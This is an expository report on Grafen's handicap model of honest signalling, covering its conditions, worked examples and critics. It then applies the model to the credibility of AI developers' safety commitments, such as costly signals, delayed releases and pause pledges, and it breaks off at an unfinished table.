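# Grafen's Handicap Model of Honest Signalling and the Credibility of AI Claims

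## How Grafen's model makes signals honest

Signalling theory is a branch of game theory, used in biology and economics, that studies communication between parties with different interests. In its basic problem, a sender knows something about itself that a receiver wants to know but cannot observe, and the sender gains if the receiver overestimates it. A peacock gains if peahens overrate its health, and a job applicant gains if an employer overrates her ability. An AI developer that knows better than its regulator how safe its system is may be in the same position. If every sender exaggerates, the receiver learns nothing from the signal and does best to ignore it. Yet animals do respond to one another's displays. In *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, the biologist Alan Grafen (1990) used a mathematical model to show when a receiver can trust a signal despite the sender's incentive to exaggerate.

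Grafen's model formalises an idea from the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi. In *Mate Selection*, Zahavi (1975) proposed that peahens prefer long, bright tails because such tails are a burden. They attract predators and slow the bird's escape, so a male that survives with one has shown a strength that a weaker male could not fake. Zahavi called the burden a handicap. He accepted that it harms both sexes, since males face more risk and effort and females have sons less fit to survive.

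Most theorists were unconvinced by Zahavi's idea. Penn and Számadó (2019) recount the objections in *The Handicap Principle*. John Maynard Smith doubted that the offspring's better quality would make up for the handicap they inherited, and several early models, including his own, failed to make the idea work. Richard Dawkins remarked that, by Zahavi's logic, selection should favour males with only one leg and one eye. In 1977 Zahavi added that males adjust the display to their own condition, and that a display of a given size harms a good male less than a poor one. Grafen built his model on this version.

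Economists already had a similar model. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes workers who are worth either 1 or 2 to an employer who cannot tell them apart before hiring. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2, and it does not change their productivity. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers get no education if 2 − y* is less than 1, and the more productive ones get y* if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2, and the employer's belief that workers with y* are more productive then proves correct. This is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which senders of different quality send different signals. If education cost all workers the same, they would all choose the same amount, producing a pooling equilibrium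 in which the signal carries no information.

### The model and its three conditions

Grafen writes about females choosing mates, but the set-up is general. Each sender has a quality q, which it cannot change and receivers cannot see. It chooses the level of an observable signal, a, which Grafen calls advertising. The receiver sees the signal and forms an estimate p, the perceived quality. A sender's strategy is a rule A(q) that assigns a signal to each quality, and a receiver's strategy is a rule P(a) that assigns an estimate to each signal. Senders "choose" only in the sense that natural selection could have produced a different rule for senders of the same quality.

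The sender's fitness, roughly its expected reproductive success, is a function w(a, p, q). The receiver loses nothing if its estimate is correct and something if it is too high or too low, so it does best with the rule that minimizes its average loss. Grafen looks for a pair of sender and receiver rules that is evolutionarily stable, meaning that once everyone uses it, no alternative does better.

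Write w₁ for the change in fitness from a little more signal, with everything else held fixed, and w₂ for the change from a slightly higher estimate. The conditions are then:

- Signalling is costly: w₁ < 0.
- A higher estimate pays: w₂ > 0.
- The ratio w₁/w₂ strictly increases with q.

The ratio w₁/w₂ is negative, so it "increases" by moving towards zero. Its negative, −w₁/w₂, is the rise in the receiver's estimate that would just offset a sender's loss from one more unit of signal. The condition is that better senders need a smaller rise. Both the loss from signalling and the gain from a better estimate matter, because a sender that loses little by signalling more still has no reason to do so if a better estimate is worth little to it.

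Differentiating the ratio with respect to q shows that the condition holds exactly when w₁₃w₂ − w₁w₂₃ is positive, where w₁₃ and w₂₃ measure how w₁ and w₂ change with quality. If a higher estimate is worth the same to all senders, w₂₃ is zero and the condition reduces to w₁₃ > 0. This is called differential cost, and it means that the same increase in the signal reduces a low-quality sender's fitness more than a high-quality sender's. Differential cost is also sufficient if high-quality senders gain more from a higher estimate.

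In one of Grafen's examples, an antelope leaps high while a lion chases it. Leaping slows its escape (w₁ < 0). A lion that thinks the antelope is athletic is more likely to chase another animal instead (w₂ > 0). The leap is more dangerous for an unathletic antelope, since the lion may attack anyway (w₁₃ > 0). Grafen adds that this shows the explanation is coherent, but that only fieldwork can show it is true.

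In this account, any antelope could leap high, but weak ones would lose more than they gained by doing so. Grafen calls this kind of signal a strategic choice handicap. He distinguishes it from a revealing handicap, such as running a race, which exposes quality directly and which he considers neither a handicap nor a signal.

### The two results and their proof

Grafen proves that if the three conditions hold, together with some technical ones (smoothness, no gaps in the range of qualities, a lowest quality and a minimum signal), then there is a stable pair of rules in which better senders signal more and receivers infer every sender's quality correctly. He also proves a converse. If there is a stable pair of rules in which better senders signal more, and a higher estimate raises the sender's fitness, then the receivers' estimates are correct, a stronger signal lowers the sender's fitness,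 and the ratio condition holds at least near the signals that senders actually use.

Both proofs rest on the sender's first-order condition. A sender of quality q, facing the rule P, picks a to maximise w(a, P(a), q). At the best level a small change in the signal makes no difference to fitness, so

w₁ + P′(a)·w₂ = 0,

where P′(a) is the rate at which the estimate rises with the signal. In the words of Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, in *Honest signalling made simple*, the marginal cost of signalling equals the marginal benefit. If the equilibrium is honest, the sender that picks a has quality P(a). Putting P(a) in the place of q gives a differential equation for the receivers' rule:

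P′(a) = −w₁(a, P(a), P(a)) / w₂(a, P(a), P(a)), starting from P(a_min) = q_min.

The receivers' estimate, P, starts at the lowest quality. With each extra unit of signal, it rises by just enough to offset the fitness that a sender of the estimated quality loses by signalling more. The starting point depends on Grafen's assumption that receivers treat a signal slightly below the lowest one in use as if it were the lowest. If the lowest signal in use were above the minimum possible, the worst sender could gain fitness by signalling slightly less, because the receivers' estimate would not fall. The worst sender must therefore already be at the minimum. P rises throughout because w₁ and w₂ have opposite signs, so inverting it gives the senders' rule A.

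It remains to show that the honest signal is the sender's best choice and not its worst. When a sender of quality q considers a little more signal, its net gain has the same sign as

w₁(a, P(a), q)/w₂(a, P(a), q) − w₁(a, P(a), P(a))/w₂(a, P(a), P(a)).

By the ratio condition, this is positive when q is greater than P(a) and negative when q is less than P(a). A sender therefore gains by raising a signal that understates its quality or lowering one that overstates it. The receivers make no errors, so they cannot improve either.

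Conversely, if better senders signal more, each signal comes from senders of only one quality, and receivers do best to infer that quality from the signal. Their estimate then rises with the signal, so P′ is positive, and the first-order condition can hold only if w₁ is negative. For each sender's signal to be optimal, the ratio must also increase with q.

Siller (1998) showed in *A Note on Errors in Grafen's Strategic Handicap Models* that the existence proof had a gap. The construction can fail for high qualities if signalling reduces fitness too little. In Siller's counterexample, the fitness lost by signalling more shrinks so fast that the receivers' estimate never rises more than 2 above the lowest quality, however large the signal, so any sender better than that cannot show it. An animal that signals by the share of its body that is black could meet this limit, since it cannot be more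 than completely black. To repair the proof, it is enough to require that −w₁/w₂ not fall to zero faster than a constant divided by a. Grafen accepted the correction, which does not affect the converse result.

Grafen concluded that "Zahavi's major claims for the handicap principle are thus vindicated", and most biologists agreed. Maynard Smith publicly apologised to Zahavi, and Dawkins withdrew his scepticism in the second edition of *The Selfish Gene*. Penn and Számadó accept the model's logic but argue that Grafen misinterpreted it, and that it supports only Zahavi's 1977 version of the principle.

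### A worked example

Grafen's own example makes the mechanism concrete. Let fitness be

w = pʳ·qᵃ.

Here q, a number between 0 and 1, is a male's chance of survival before he pays for any extra display. Signalling at level a turns it into qᵃ, which is smaller. The number of mates he gets if he survives is proportional to pʳ, where r measures how choosy females are; roughly, each picks the best of r + 1 males. In this case w₁/w₂ = p·ln q / r, which increases with q as required. The differential equation becomes P′ = −P·ln P / r, and its solution, turned round to give the senders' rule, is

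A(q) = a₀ − r·ln(ln q / ln q₀),

with q₀ the lowest quality and a₀ the minimum signal.

If q₀ = 0.2, a₀ = 1 and r = 3, males of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 signal at levels 1, 3.53 and 6.93. The table gives each male's fitness if he sends his own signal or either of the other two.

| True quality | Signal 1 (estimate 0.2) | Signal 3.53 (estimate 0.5) | Signal 6.93 (estimate 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | **0.0016** | 0.0004 | 0.000007 |
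| 0.5 | 0.0040 | **0.0108** | 0.0042 |
| 0.8 | 0.0064 | 0.0569 | **0.1091** |

In every row the honest signal does best. A male of quality 0.5 would survive with probability 0.5 at the minimum signal, but with probability 0.087 at his honest signal. This loss of survival is his equilibrium cost. If he imitated a male of quality 0.8, his survival would drop to 0.008, and this larger loss is the cost of cheating. The imitation would bring him about four times as many mates if he lived, but it would cut his chance of living to less than a tenth of the honest level. For a male of quality 0.8, the same increase in signal, from 3.53 to 6.93, only about halves survival, so the fourfold gain in mates outweighs the loss.

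The example also shows why Grafen needs a ratio. With the estimate held at 0.5, that step takes 0.030 off the fitness of the better male and only 0.010 off that of the worse one, because the better male has more to lose. But after that step, raising the estimate from 0.5 to 0.8 adds 0.083 to the better male's fitness and only 0.003 to the other's. Differential cost in the simple sense reappears if losses are measured as proportions of fitness. The logarithm of fitness is r·ln p + a·ln q, so a given rise in the estimate increases it equally for every male, while a unit of signal lowers it by −ln q, which is smaller for better males. Grafen notes that rescaling fitness in this way leaves his conditions unchanged.

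Survival is 0.2 for the worst male, 0.087 for the middling one and 0.213 for the best, so it does not rise steadily with quality. A biologist who expected males with bigger displays to die sooner could therefore be misled, because the males differ in quality to begin with. At equilibrium, signal size, quality, attractiveness and net fitness all rise together.

Males signal more when females are choosier. With r = 4, the male of quality 0.8 signals at 8.90. Males also signal more when the range of quality extends lower. If the lowest quality is 0.01 instead of 0.2, the same male has to signal at 10.08 when r = 3. Each male must signal enough that the male just below him in quality would not gain by copying him, so extending the range downward raises the signals of all the males above. As the lowest quality approaches zero, the signals grow without limit.

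### Limits that Grafen states

The model covers only persuasive signalling, where the sender wants a high estimate of its quality whether or not that estimate is right. Worker bees that tell one another where food is have little reason to deceive, so their signals don't have to be wasteful to be honest. Grafen also assumes that senders know their own quality exactly, and that receivers read the signal perfectly but cannot see quality at all. He thinks these assumptions do little harm, because anything a receiver observes directly is not a signal, and a sender cannot signal its quality without knowing it. He guesses, without proving it, that the signal would still correlate with quality if receivers also misread it.

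Grafen's model treats quality and signal as single numbers. If females judged a tail by both length and breadth, the males' signalling rule would trace a path through the possible combinations, and its stability would depend on how females responded to combinations off that path, which no male displays. Grafen leaves that problem open. He also leaves out differences among receivers, although they may want different things from a mate.

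More seriously, the model does not specify what receivers do with the estimates they form, a gap that Grafen credits the biologist Olof Leimar with pointing out. The model simply assumes the benefit of a high estimate as part of w, but in a real population that benefit depends on what everyone else does. If males die of their displays, for instance, females meet fewer of them and may become less choosy, which changes the benefit of a high estimate. Grafen addressed this with a fuller model of mate choice in a companion paper. He concedes that his proof that an equilibrium exists does not help where w shifts with the strategies in use. The converse result still holds, because it concerns only the costs and benefits in a population already at equilibrium, which are also the quantities a field biologist could hope to measure.

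To address Maynard Smith's old worry that females bear the cost of the handicap through their sons, Grafen reworked the model so that females care about a male's survival after the cost of display. With the numbers used above, the signals fall to 1, 1.88 and 4.40 but remain honest. This result may be fragile, because Penn and Számadó cite a later model by Nöldeke and Samuelson in which an equilibrium existed only if females did not bear the cost.

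### Where cheats fit in

Nobody cheats in the basic model, because a given signal does equal harm to all males of the same quality. Grafen introduces cheats by adding a second group of males, whom signalling harms much less than it harms other males of the same quality. They therefore signal more, and send the same signal as males of higher quality. Receivers have no other information, so they must treat all senders of that signal alike. They estimate the average quality of those senders, which is too high for the cheats and too low for the rest.

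When some signallers cheat, signals are honest only on average. Hurd (2010), in *Honest Signaling*, compares this to a city where 5% of $20 bills are counterfeit, so everyone accepts a $20 bill as worth $19. Nobody is exactly fooled, but holders of genuine bills lose a dollar on each. Grafen likewise calls cheating a kind of tax on the meaning of the signal.

Grafen's biological example is Batesian mimicry, in which edible prey have the bright colours of nasty-tasting species. Predators that have learned to avoid bright prey leave the mimics alone, which raises the question of why all edible prey are not bright. Grafen answers that brightness has other disadvantages, such as attracting predators that have not learned to avoid it or do not mind the taste. Mimics are the edible species for which these disadvantages happen to be small. Bright colours remain a reliable warning only as long as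 the disadvantages are generally smaller for nasty species than for edible ones.

Grafen expects bluffing especially in contests where both sides signal. The cost of a threat depends on whether the opponent backs down or attacks, and a contestant gains by making a threat when it has private reason to expect a lower cost than the opponent supposes. Opponents cannot detect individual bluffs, but selection has adjusted their response to how often such threats are empty. If cheats of either kind become too common, receivers do better to ignore the signal, and honest senders can no longer use it either.

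## Whether cost or the penalty for cheating keeps signals honest

Grafen concluded from his model that stable persuasive signalling "necessitates honesty, which necessitates waste" (quoted in Fromhage and Henshaw, 2022, *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*). His critics reply that honesty depends on the penalty for cheating, and that an honest sender may lose nothing by signalling. Which view is right affects what a receiver should look for. An AI developer's commitment, for example, could be credible because keeping it takes a large sacrifice or because breaking it would bring a large penalty.

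### Grafen's case for waste

Grafen bases his argument on his converse result, in which only the cost of signalling more keeps a sender from exaggerating. He concludes that any character that signals quality "must be a handicap". Selection favours such a character because it lowers one component of fitness, and the receivers' response more than makes up for the loss.

The argument is strongest where quality varies continuously, because every sender above the lowest then has rivals only slightly worse than itself. If the cost of a signal changes gradually with quality, as the argument assumes, a signal that was free for the better sender would be nearly free for these rivals, and they would copy it.

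### What a cheat would pay

In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025) bring together objections that Hurd, Lachmann and colleagues, and Getty had developed since 1995. They argue that the signals in Grafen's model are both honest and costly, but that he was wrong to infer that they are honest because they are costly.

A case with two types of sender makes the difference exact. Suppose that being taken for a high type is worth B to either type, and that not signalling costs nothing and brings nothing. The high type signals if its cost is at most B, and the low type stays silent if its cost is at least B. The types therefore separate when

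cost to the high type ≤ B ≤ cost to the low type.

If the two types benefit unequally, each type's cost has to be compared with its own benefit.

| Benefit (high, low) | Cost (high, low) | Net gain from signalling (high, low) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 | 0, 12 | 10, −2 | Only the high type signals, for free |
| 10, 10 | 8, 8 | 2, 2 | Both would signal, so the signal carries no information |
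| 10, 5 | 8, 8 | 2, −3 | Only the high type signals, and pays 8 |

In the top row, cheating would cost 12, but nobody cheats at equilibrium, so an observer would see senders incur no cost. In the middle row, the signal is costly but useless. A cost to honest senders is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for honesty.

The bottom row resembles Godfray's model of begging chicks, in which a hungry chick gains more from food than a well-fed one. Grafen is partly right in this case, because if the signal costs both types the same, it must cost at least 5 to deter the low type, and the high type must also bear that cost. Honest signalling can cost the high type nothing only if the two types' costs differ or the low type has nothing to gain.

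Honest signalling can also be costless when quality varies continuously. *Costly signalling theories* (Fraser 2011) describes a model by Lachmann and colleagues in which a sender can signal any level up to its true quality at no cost, but dies if it exaggerates at all. Because the cost jumps just above each sender's true quality, even a slightly worse sender cannot survive copying a better one. This is consistent with the core of Grafen's converse result, that a sender must lose by signalling above its honest level. That result concerns the cost of the next unit of signal. It does not show that the honest signal itself is costly unless every earlier unit was costly too, as Grafen assumes.

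Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, generalised the point. In their model the sender asks for an amount z of something that the receiver holds. The benefit to the sender is B(z), and the receiver does best to give ẑ, which depends on the sender's quality. They worked out which function T must be added to B so that the sender, too, does best at ẑ:

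T = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …, with ε > 0.

The second term removes the sender's incentive to ask for more than ẑ, and the third makes ẑ the sender's best choice rather than its worst. D(q) is what an honest sender of quality q loses or gains at equilibrium. Neither condition depends on it, so it can be negative (a cost), zero or positive (a benefit). When fitness components multiply, the terms are no longer independent, but honest signals can still exist without a cost, or even with a benefit. Grafen's model excludes such signals by assuming that costs rise steadily with the signal and that the worst sender has no signalling cost.

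Part of this result follows simply from D(q) being the same whatever the sender asks for, which means it cannot influence the sender's choice. Paying every good sender a fixed subsidy would make a costly signal profitable without changing anyone's reason to send it.

### An experiment with people

In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022) tested the two explanations on 196 students in Budapest. In each of 20 rounds, a sender of high or low quality chose one of two symbols, and a receiver who could not see the sender's quality decided whether to hand over a resource. The sender earned 1,200 forints if the receiver handed it over. The receiver earned 1,200 forints for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one.

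The experimenters varied the price of switching to the "high-intensity" symbol. In three treatments it was 1,500 forints for low-quality senders and 200 for high-quality ones. In three others it was 1,500 for everyone, and in the last three it was zero. Within each group of three, high-quality senders paid 100 forints for the high-intensity symbol itself in one treatment, got it for free in another and received 100 for using it in the third.

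Signals were more honest when high-quality senders paid less to switch than low-quality senders did, but the amount high-quality senders paid for their symbol made no clear difference. Signals matched quality 71% of the time when switching was cheaper for high-quality senders, 56% when everyone paid the same 1,500, and 49%, about the level of chance, when switching was free. They matched 60% of the time when high-quality senders paid for the symbol, 57% when they got it for free and 59% when they received money, and these differences were not statistically significant. Separation of the two types was far from complete even under the most favourable prices. In the last rounds, over 90% of low-quality senders avoided the high-intensity symbol, but only about 65% of high-quality senders used it. Over all rounds with these prices, receivers decided correctly 58% of the time.

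High-quality senders still made a sacrifice when they sent the "profitable" signal. They received 100 for the high-intensity symbol but would have received 300 for the other one, so they gave up 200, the same amount as in every treatment where the two types faced different prices. The experiment therefore supports the view that what matters is the difference in price between signals, not the total paid. The clearest test of whether honesty can be free would make switching signals free for high-quality senders but expensive for low-quality ones, and no treatment did this.

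### Getty's objection to adding costs and benefits

Biologists often put Grafen's condition in terms of survival. In Getty's example, which Fromhage and Henshaw repeat, a good peacock with 100 eyespots should be able to add another at a smaller cost to survival than a poor peacock with 100. Getty objected that this criterion treats fitness as benefits minus costs. Survival and mating success multiply, because a male must be alive to mate.

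Grafen's own example, w = pʳ·qᵃ, supports Getty's argument. One more unit of signal multiplies survival by q. At a signal of 3.53, a male of quality 0.8 survives with probability 0.455, and another unit cuts this to 0.364. For a male of quality 0.5, the probability drops from 0.087 to 0.043. The better male's survival probability falls by about twice as much, so the eyespot test fails even though the signals are honest. Under simple differential cost, w₁₃ should be positive, but it is negative at the honest signals of all three males in the worked example.

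Grafen's theorem still holds, because its condition applies to the ratio w₁/w₂, not to survival alone. But a biologist who measured only lost survival would wrongly conclude that the signal could not be honest.

Getty's replacement condition is that the net fitness gain from signalling slightly more must increase with quality. This holds in Grafen's example, but it is so abstract that it gives little idea of how often it holds in nature. Fromhage and Henshaw argue that honesty is likely because fitness is the product of mating success and survival. A male divides a budget between attracting mates and staying alive, and a unit spent on either is worth more when he already has a lot of the other. A male with a larger budget therefore tends to spend more on both.

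In one of their examples, spending u on the signal brings mating success of 1.5u − 0.7u², and survival equals the remaining budget. If fitness were the sum of the two, every male with a budget of at least 0.36 would spend 0.36, and the signal would not distinguish these males' budgets. If fitness is the product, a male with a budget of 0.5 does best by spending 0.23, and one with a budget of 1 does best by spending 0.43. Honesty can still break down if survival rises at an accelerating rate with the resources put into it, since the males with the largest budgets may then shift resources away from the signal.

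### Evidence from animals

The critics say decades of fieldwork have produced no clear case of a signal that is honest because it is wasteful. According to the 2023 paper by Számadó and colleagues, the peacock's train does not hinder movement, and males with longer trains take off faster than those with shorter ones. Begging calls also appear to burden chicks much less than biologists once assumed.

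These findings are stronger evidence against Zahavi's claim that signals must be wasteful than against Grafen's conditions. Fast take-off in long-trained peacocks is expected if better males grow longer trains, just as rich people can own both bigger houses and bigger cars. It does not show how much a long train would harm a weak male. The 2025 review by Számadó and colleagues also cites Andersson's experiment altering male widowbirds' tails as evidence that large signals are beneficial investments. But signals in Grafen's model also benefit their bearers on balance.

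The same review acknowledges some support for differential marginal cost. Penn and Számadó complain that very few researchers tried to test Grafen's model directly, and that most measured the absolute cost of honest signals instead, often using energy spent as a stand-in for fitness lost.

The review proposes replacing the handicap principle with "signalling trade-off theory". A trade-off exists when a sender cannot increase one thing, such as mating success, without reducing another, such as survival. Signals are honest when high-quality senders get a better trade-off than low-quality ones, and dishonesty should appear when that advantage disappears. For instance, an animal close to death has little future survival to lose, so it may put more effort into display whatever its condition. Many, though not all, studies have found such late bursts of display.

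### From cheap cues to costly handicaps

Grafen has since moved away from both parts of his claim that stable signals are honest and costly. *Dishonesty and the handicap principle* (Johnstone and Grafen, 1993) showed that stable signals need to be honest only on average, and concluded that perfect honesty will almost never occur. *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018) accepts that honest signals can have almost no cost.

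Their model starts from a trait that is useful apart from signalling, such as a tail that helps a bird to fly. The most useful size increases with a male's quality at a rate β, and a male loses fitness if his trait is larger or smaller than the size most useful to him. Once females use the trait to judge males, every male except the worst exaggerates it. A low-quality male has to exaggerate more to match a high-quality one, so he loses more fitness. The model derives this difference and doesn't need to assume it separately.

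The slope β determines how much fitness honest males lose by exaggerating. With the model's other parameters set to 1, the exaggeration approaches 1/β for males well above the lowest quality. At β = 0.5, such males lose about 86% of the fitness they would have at their most useful size if females judged them the same. They lose 12% at β = 2 and only 0.5% at β = 10. When the slope is steep, even a slightly worse rival would lose a lot by copying, so better males hardly need to exaggerate. Biernaskie and colleagues suggest that the barn swallow's modest tail may have begun as a strong cue of quality and the peacock's train as a weak one. Biologists could test the model by estimating β in different species.

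### Words and predictions

Much of the remaining dispute is about terminology. Grafen's ratio already compares the loss from stronger signalling with the gain from a more favourable estimate, so the critics' "differential trade-off" is close to his condition without the word "handicap". Biernaskie and colleagues call the whole range from cheap cues to handicaps "costly signalling", because faking is too costly across that range. The critics want to drop the term because readers take it to mean that honest senders must bear a cost.

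Fraser defends the broad use for signals kept honest by punishment. Standard overviews by Maynard Smith and Harper and by Searcy and Nowicki had excluded these signals, partly because honest senders need not bear any cost and partly because punishing is itself costly and needs an explanation. Fraser replies that both books include signals whose cost comes from an attack by the receiver, even though attacking is also costly. Receivers may also punish liars at no extra cost by choosing other partners. For Fraser, the essential idea is that a signal costs a dishonest sender more than an honest one. Penn and Számadó agree that punishment can keep signals honest, but deny that this is a handicap.

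Huttegger, Bruner and Zollman make a more substantial objection in *The handicap principle is an artifact* (2015). Biologists usually separate signals that a sender could fake at a cost from indexes, which it cannot fake at all. Huttegger and colleagues argue that this division comes from how popular models are built, and that without it cost is only one of several things that prevent deception, and probably not the most important.

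Cost and difficulty of faking can together deter cheating when neither would alone. Suppose that being believed is worth 10, that an attempt to signal costs either type 4, and that a low type's attempt succeeds only 30% of the time. The low type's expected benefit is 3, which is less than the cost, so it does not try. The high type always succeeds and gains 6 after the cost. The low type would try if attempts were free, or if its attempts always succeeded, since it would then get 10 at a cost of 4.

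Fraser distinguishes intrinsic costs, such as the energy needed to grow a tail, from costs that others impose, such as an attack. Lachmann and colleagues predicted that signals would have high intrinsic costs when receivers have to act before they can verify a quality. Where verification is easy, these costs can be low, because receivers can catch and punish liars. The prediction fits the peacock, whose genetic quality shows only in his offspring, and the fulmar, a seabird whose rivals can quickly test its readiness to fight over food.

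Fraser offers two possible exceptions. A gazelle's leaps appear to have a high intrinsic cost, even though a predator can test the gazelle's speed by chasing it. Parents cannot easily verify a chick's hunger before feeding it, but the main cost of begging may be that predators hear it. Biologists still dispute the facts in both cases, and Fraser presents the cases as reasons for more research, not as a refutation.

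## The case for costly signals from AI developers, states and AI systems

Regulators, rival companies and foreign governments often have to respond to claims about AI before they can verify them. *Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, recommends costly signals for these situations. It defines them as statements or actions that expose the sender to political, reputational or monetary loss if it fails to keep its word. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* argues that statements are easy to make, but an accidental escalation between rival powers would harm all of them.

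The writers who hold this view came to it through economics, international relations or Zahavi's work. *Undermining Mental Proof* (2024), for instance, draws on Spence and Zahavi. No published work appears to apply Grafen's equations to claims about AI, although *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) cites his paper. The comparisons below between a careful and a careless developer are therefore this report's own, derived from Grafen's conditions, unless the text attributes them to a source.

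### Four kinds of cost

Imbrie and colleagues use a classification by the political scientist Kai Quek. In 1997, James Fearon had described two kinds of costly signal between states, sinking costs and tying hands. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) observed that they differ in when the sender incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. He derived two more kinds, installment costs and reducible costs, from the other combinations of these features.

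| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does keeping its word change the cost? | AI example from Imbrie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems, or accounting for the chips in data centres |
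| Reducible costs | At once | Yes, it can recover some of the cost | Investment in more interpretable models |

CSET defines costly signals by the penalty for failing to keep one's word, a definition that fits only tying hands and reducible costs. A sender bears sunk and installment costs whatever it does later, so these costs do not penalise cheating. They can still separate careful developers from careless ones, but only if they hurt careless developers more or if careless developers gain less from being believed.

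A public promise to test models separates careful developers from careless ones only if someone would notice a breach and punish it. A careless developer is more likely to break the promise, so it expects a larger penalty. A testing facility costs every developer about the same to build, so it separates them only if a careful developer would benefit from using it and a careless one would leave it idle. Chip accounting also costs every developer about the same to run, but it hurts a developer that wants to hide a training run.

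Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model reaches its outputs, is an example of how a reducible cost could work. Suppose the tools cost 6, using them avoids failures worth 4, and being believed is worth 5. A careful developer then pays a net 2 and gains 3 overall. A careless developer that buys the tools but never uses them pays the full 6 and loses 1. The difference disappears if the tools also help build more capable products, because the careless developer would then recover its money too.

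Imbrie and colleagues' best-known example is Anthropic's delay in releasing its chatbot, Claude. In their reading, the company made its commitment to safety more credible by holding the model back until a competitor had released a similar one and accepting the loss of future revenue. They class this loss as an installment cost, and contrast the delay with the "system card" on risks that OpenAI published with GPT-4. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar account on a 2026 podcast, as NDTV reported. He said the company had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and kept it back to avoid setting off a race. Claude came out in March 2023, and by then Anthropic had lost the lead in the market.

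The revenue Anthropic lost by delaying a model's release in 2022 does not by itself show that it was careful, since a careless company would have lost as much by waiting. But the two could differ in what they gain, because a company that wants to prevent a race benefits from the delay itself, while any other company gains only the reputation. The size of the loss in hindsight is also a poor guide, because the decision shows only what Anthropic was willing to risk given what it knew then. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a model was held back for safety or was not ready to sell.

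### How receivers respond to costs

Quek tested the four mechanisms in 2017 on 1,707 American adults. They read that Country X had threatened war unless Country Z left a disputed territory. Each person saw one mechanism with a cost of 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly", and rated from 0 to 6 how likely X was to carry out its threat. In the reducible-cost version, X got the whole cost back if it carried out the threat. The table gives the average ratings.

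| Mechanism | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk, tied-hands and reducible costs all made the threat significantly more credible than a costless one. High installment costs did not, perhaps because people discount future payments. Among low costs, only reducible ones made the threat more credible. Quek suggests that small costs of the other kinds may reveal a lack of resolve.

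The advantage of reducible costs may be partly due to the wording. At a cost of 0 all four signals are equivalent, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. With either tied-hands or reducible costs of the same size, X ends up paying nothing if it carries out the threat and the full cost if it does not. Respondents rated these two signals almost the same at both the low and the high cost. Reducible costs appear to work better mainly because their costless version was rated lower.

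These ratings measure how persuasive a signal is, and a persuasive signal need not be honest. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, had studied both senders and receivers in games that paid participants according to the outcome. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts. But receivers gave way about as often without the signal as with it, which the senders had not expected. The signal cost 2 on the same ten-point scale, a level that also failed to persuade people in the later survey. In theory, that was enough to separate the two types of sender, so receivers overlooked real information. Grafen's receivers would not do so for long, because selection would favour those that used the signal. A government that has to interpret a rival's AI policy only once is not corrected in this way.

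Yarhi-Milo, Renshon and Kertzer (2018) reported more favourable evidence in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*. In their survey experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, both of Fearon's mechanisms made resolve more credible to the politicians as well as to the public. The politicians differed considerably in how credible they found the signals, and their views on foreign policy explained this better than their military or political experience did. The same signal from an AI developer may likewise reassure one regulator but not another, which Grafen's model leaves out because it treats all receivers as alike.

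### How developers signal good intent

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) defines a "beneficence signal" as anything observable from which others can infer whether a company's technology and methods are likely to benefit society. Examples include ethics principles, fairness scores and agreements to independent audits, as well as things a company does without meaning to communicate. Published principles are weak evidence on their own, because a company can publish them whether or not it intends to follow them. The employees who drafted them may be sincere while the company's incentives push it to act against them.

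Rosenstock recommends signals that are hard to send unless the claim is true. Where faking is possible, a cost can discourage it, as long as honest senders can bear that cost. Like Huttegger and colleagues, Rosenstock sees cost and difficulty of faking as two ways of describing the same incentive. An earlier model by Rosenstock and O'Connor supports this. Its players meet repeatedly and can apologise after cheating one another. Cooperation survives insincere apologies if apologising is either costly or hard to fake, and if players meet the same partners often enough, as a developer and its regulator probably do.

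The two remedies differ more for a developer in a competitive market. An expensive signal costs honest companies money too, and Rosenstock warns that it may be incompatible with commercial success. If careful developers lose market share by signalling, receivers learn which developers are careful, but careless ones control more of the industry.

Rewards can also make a signal uninformative. Rosenstock cites Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Under the two-type inequality from the previous section, one reason is that the reward can outgrow the cost of faking. If faking a good fairness score costs 10, the score is informative when it brings 5 in extra business, but not once regulators and customers reward it with 15.

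### A pledge to pause

Some developers have promised to stop development if their systems become too dangerous. Invented numbers can illustrate when such a pledge would be informative. Suppose a pause costs 20 and being believed is worth 5. A careful developer expects to cross the danger threshold with probability 0.1, and a careless one with probability 0.5. If the pledge is binding, its expected cost is 2 for the careful developer and 10 for the careless one, so only the careful developer makes it.

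Now suppose that a developer can drop the pledge for a penalty of 3, such as some bad publicity. Neither developer would accept a pause that costs 20 when it could take the penalty instead, so their expected costs fall to at most 0.3 and 1.5. Both then make the pledge, and it no longer distinguishes them.

| Penalty for dropping the pledge | Expected cost (careful, careless) | Who makes the pledge | What happens at the threshold |
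|---|---|---|---|
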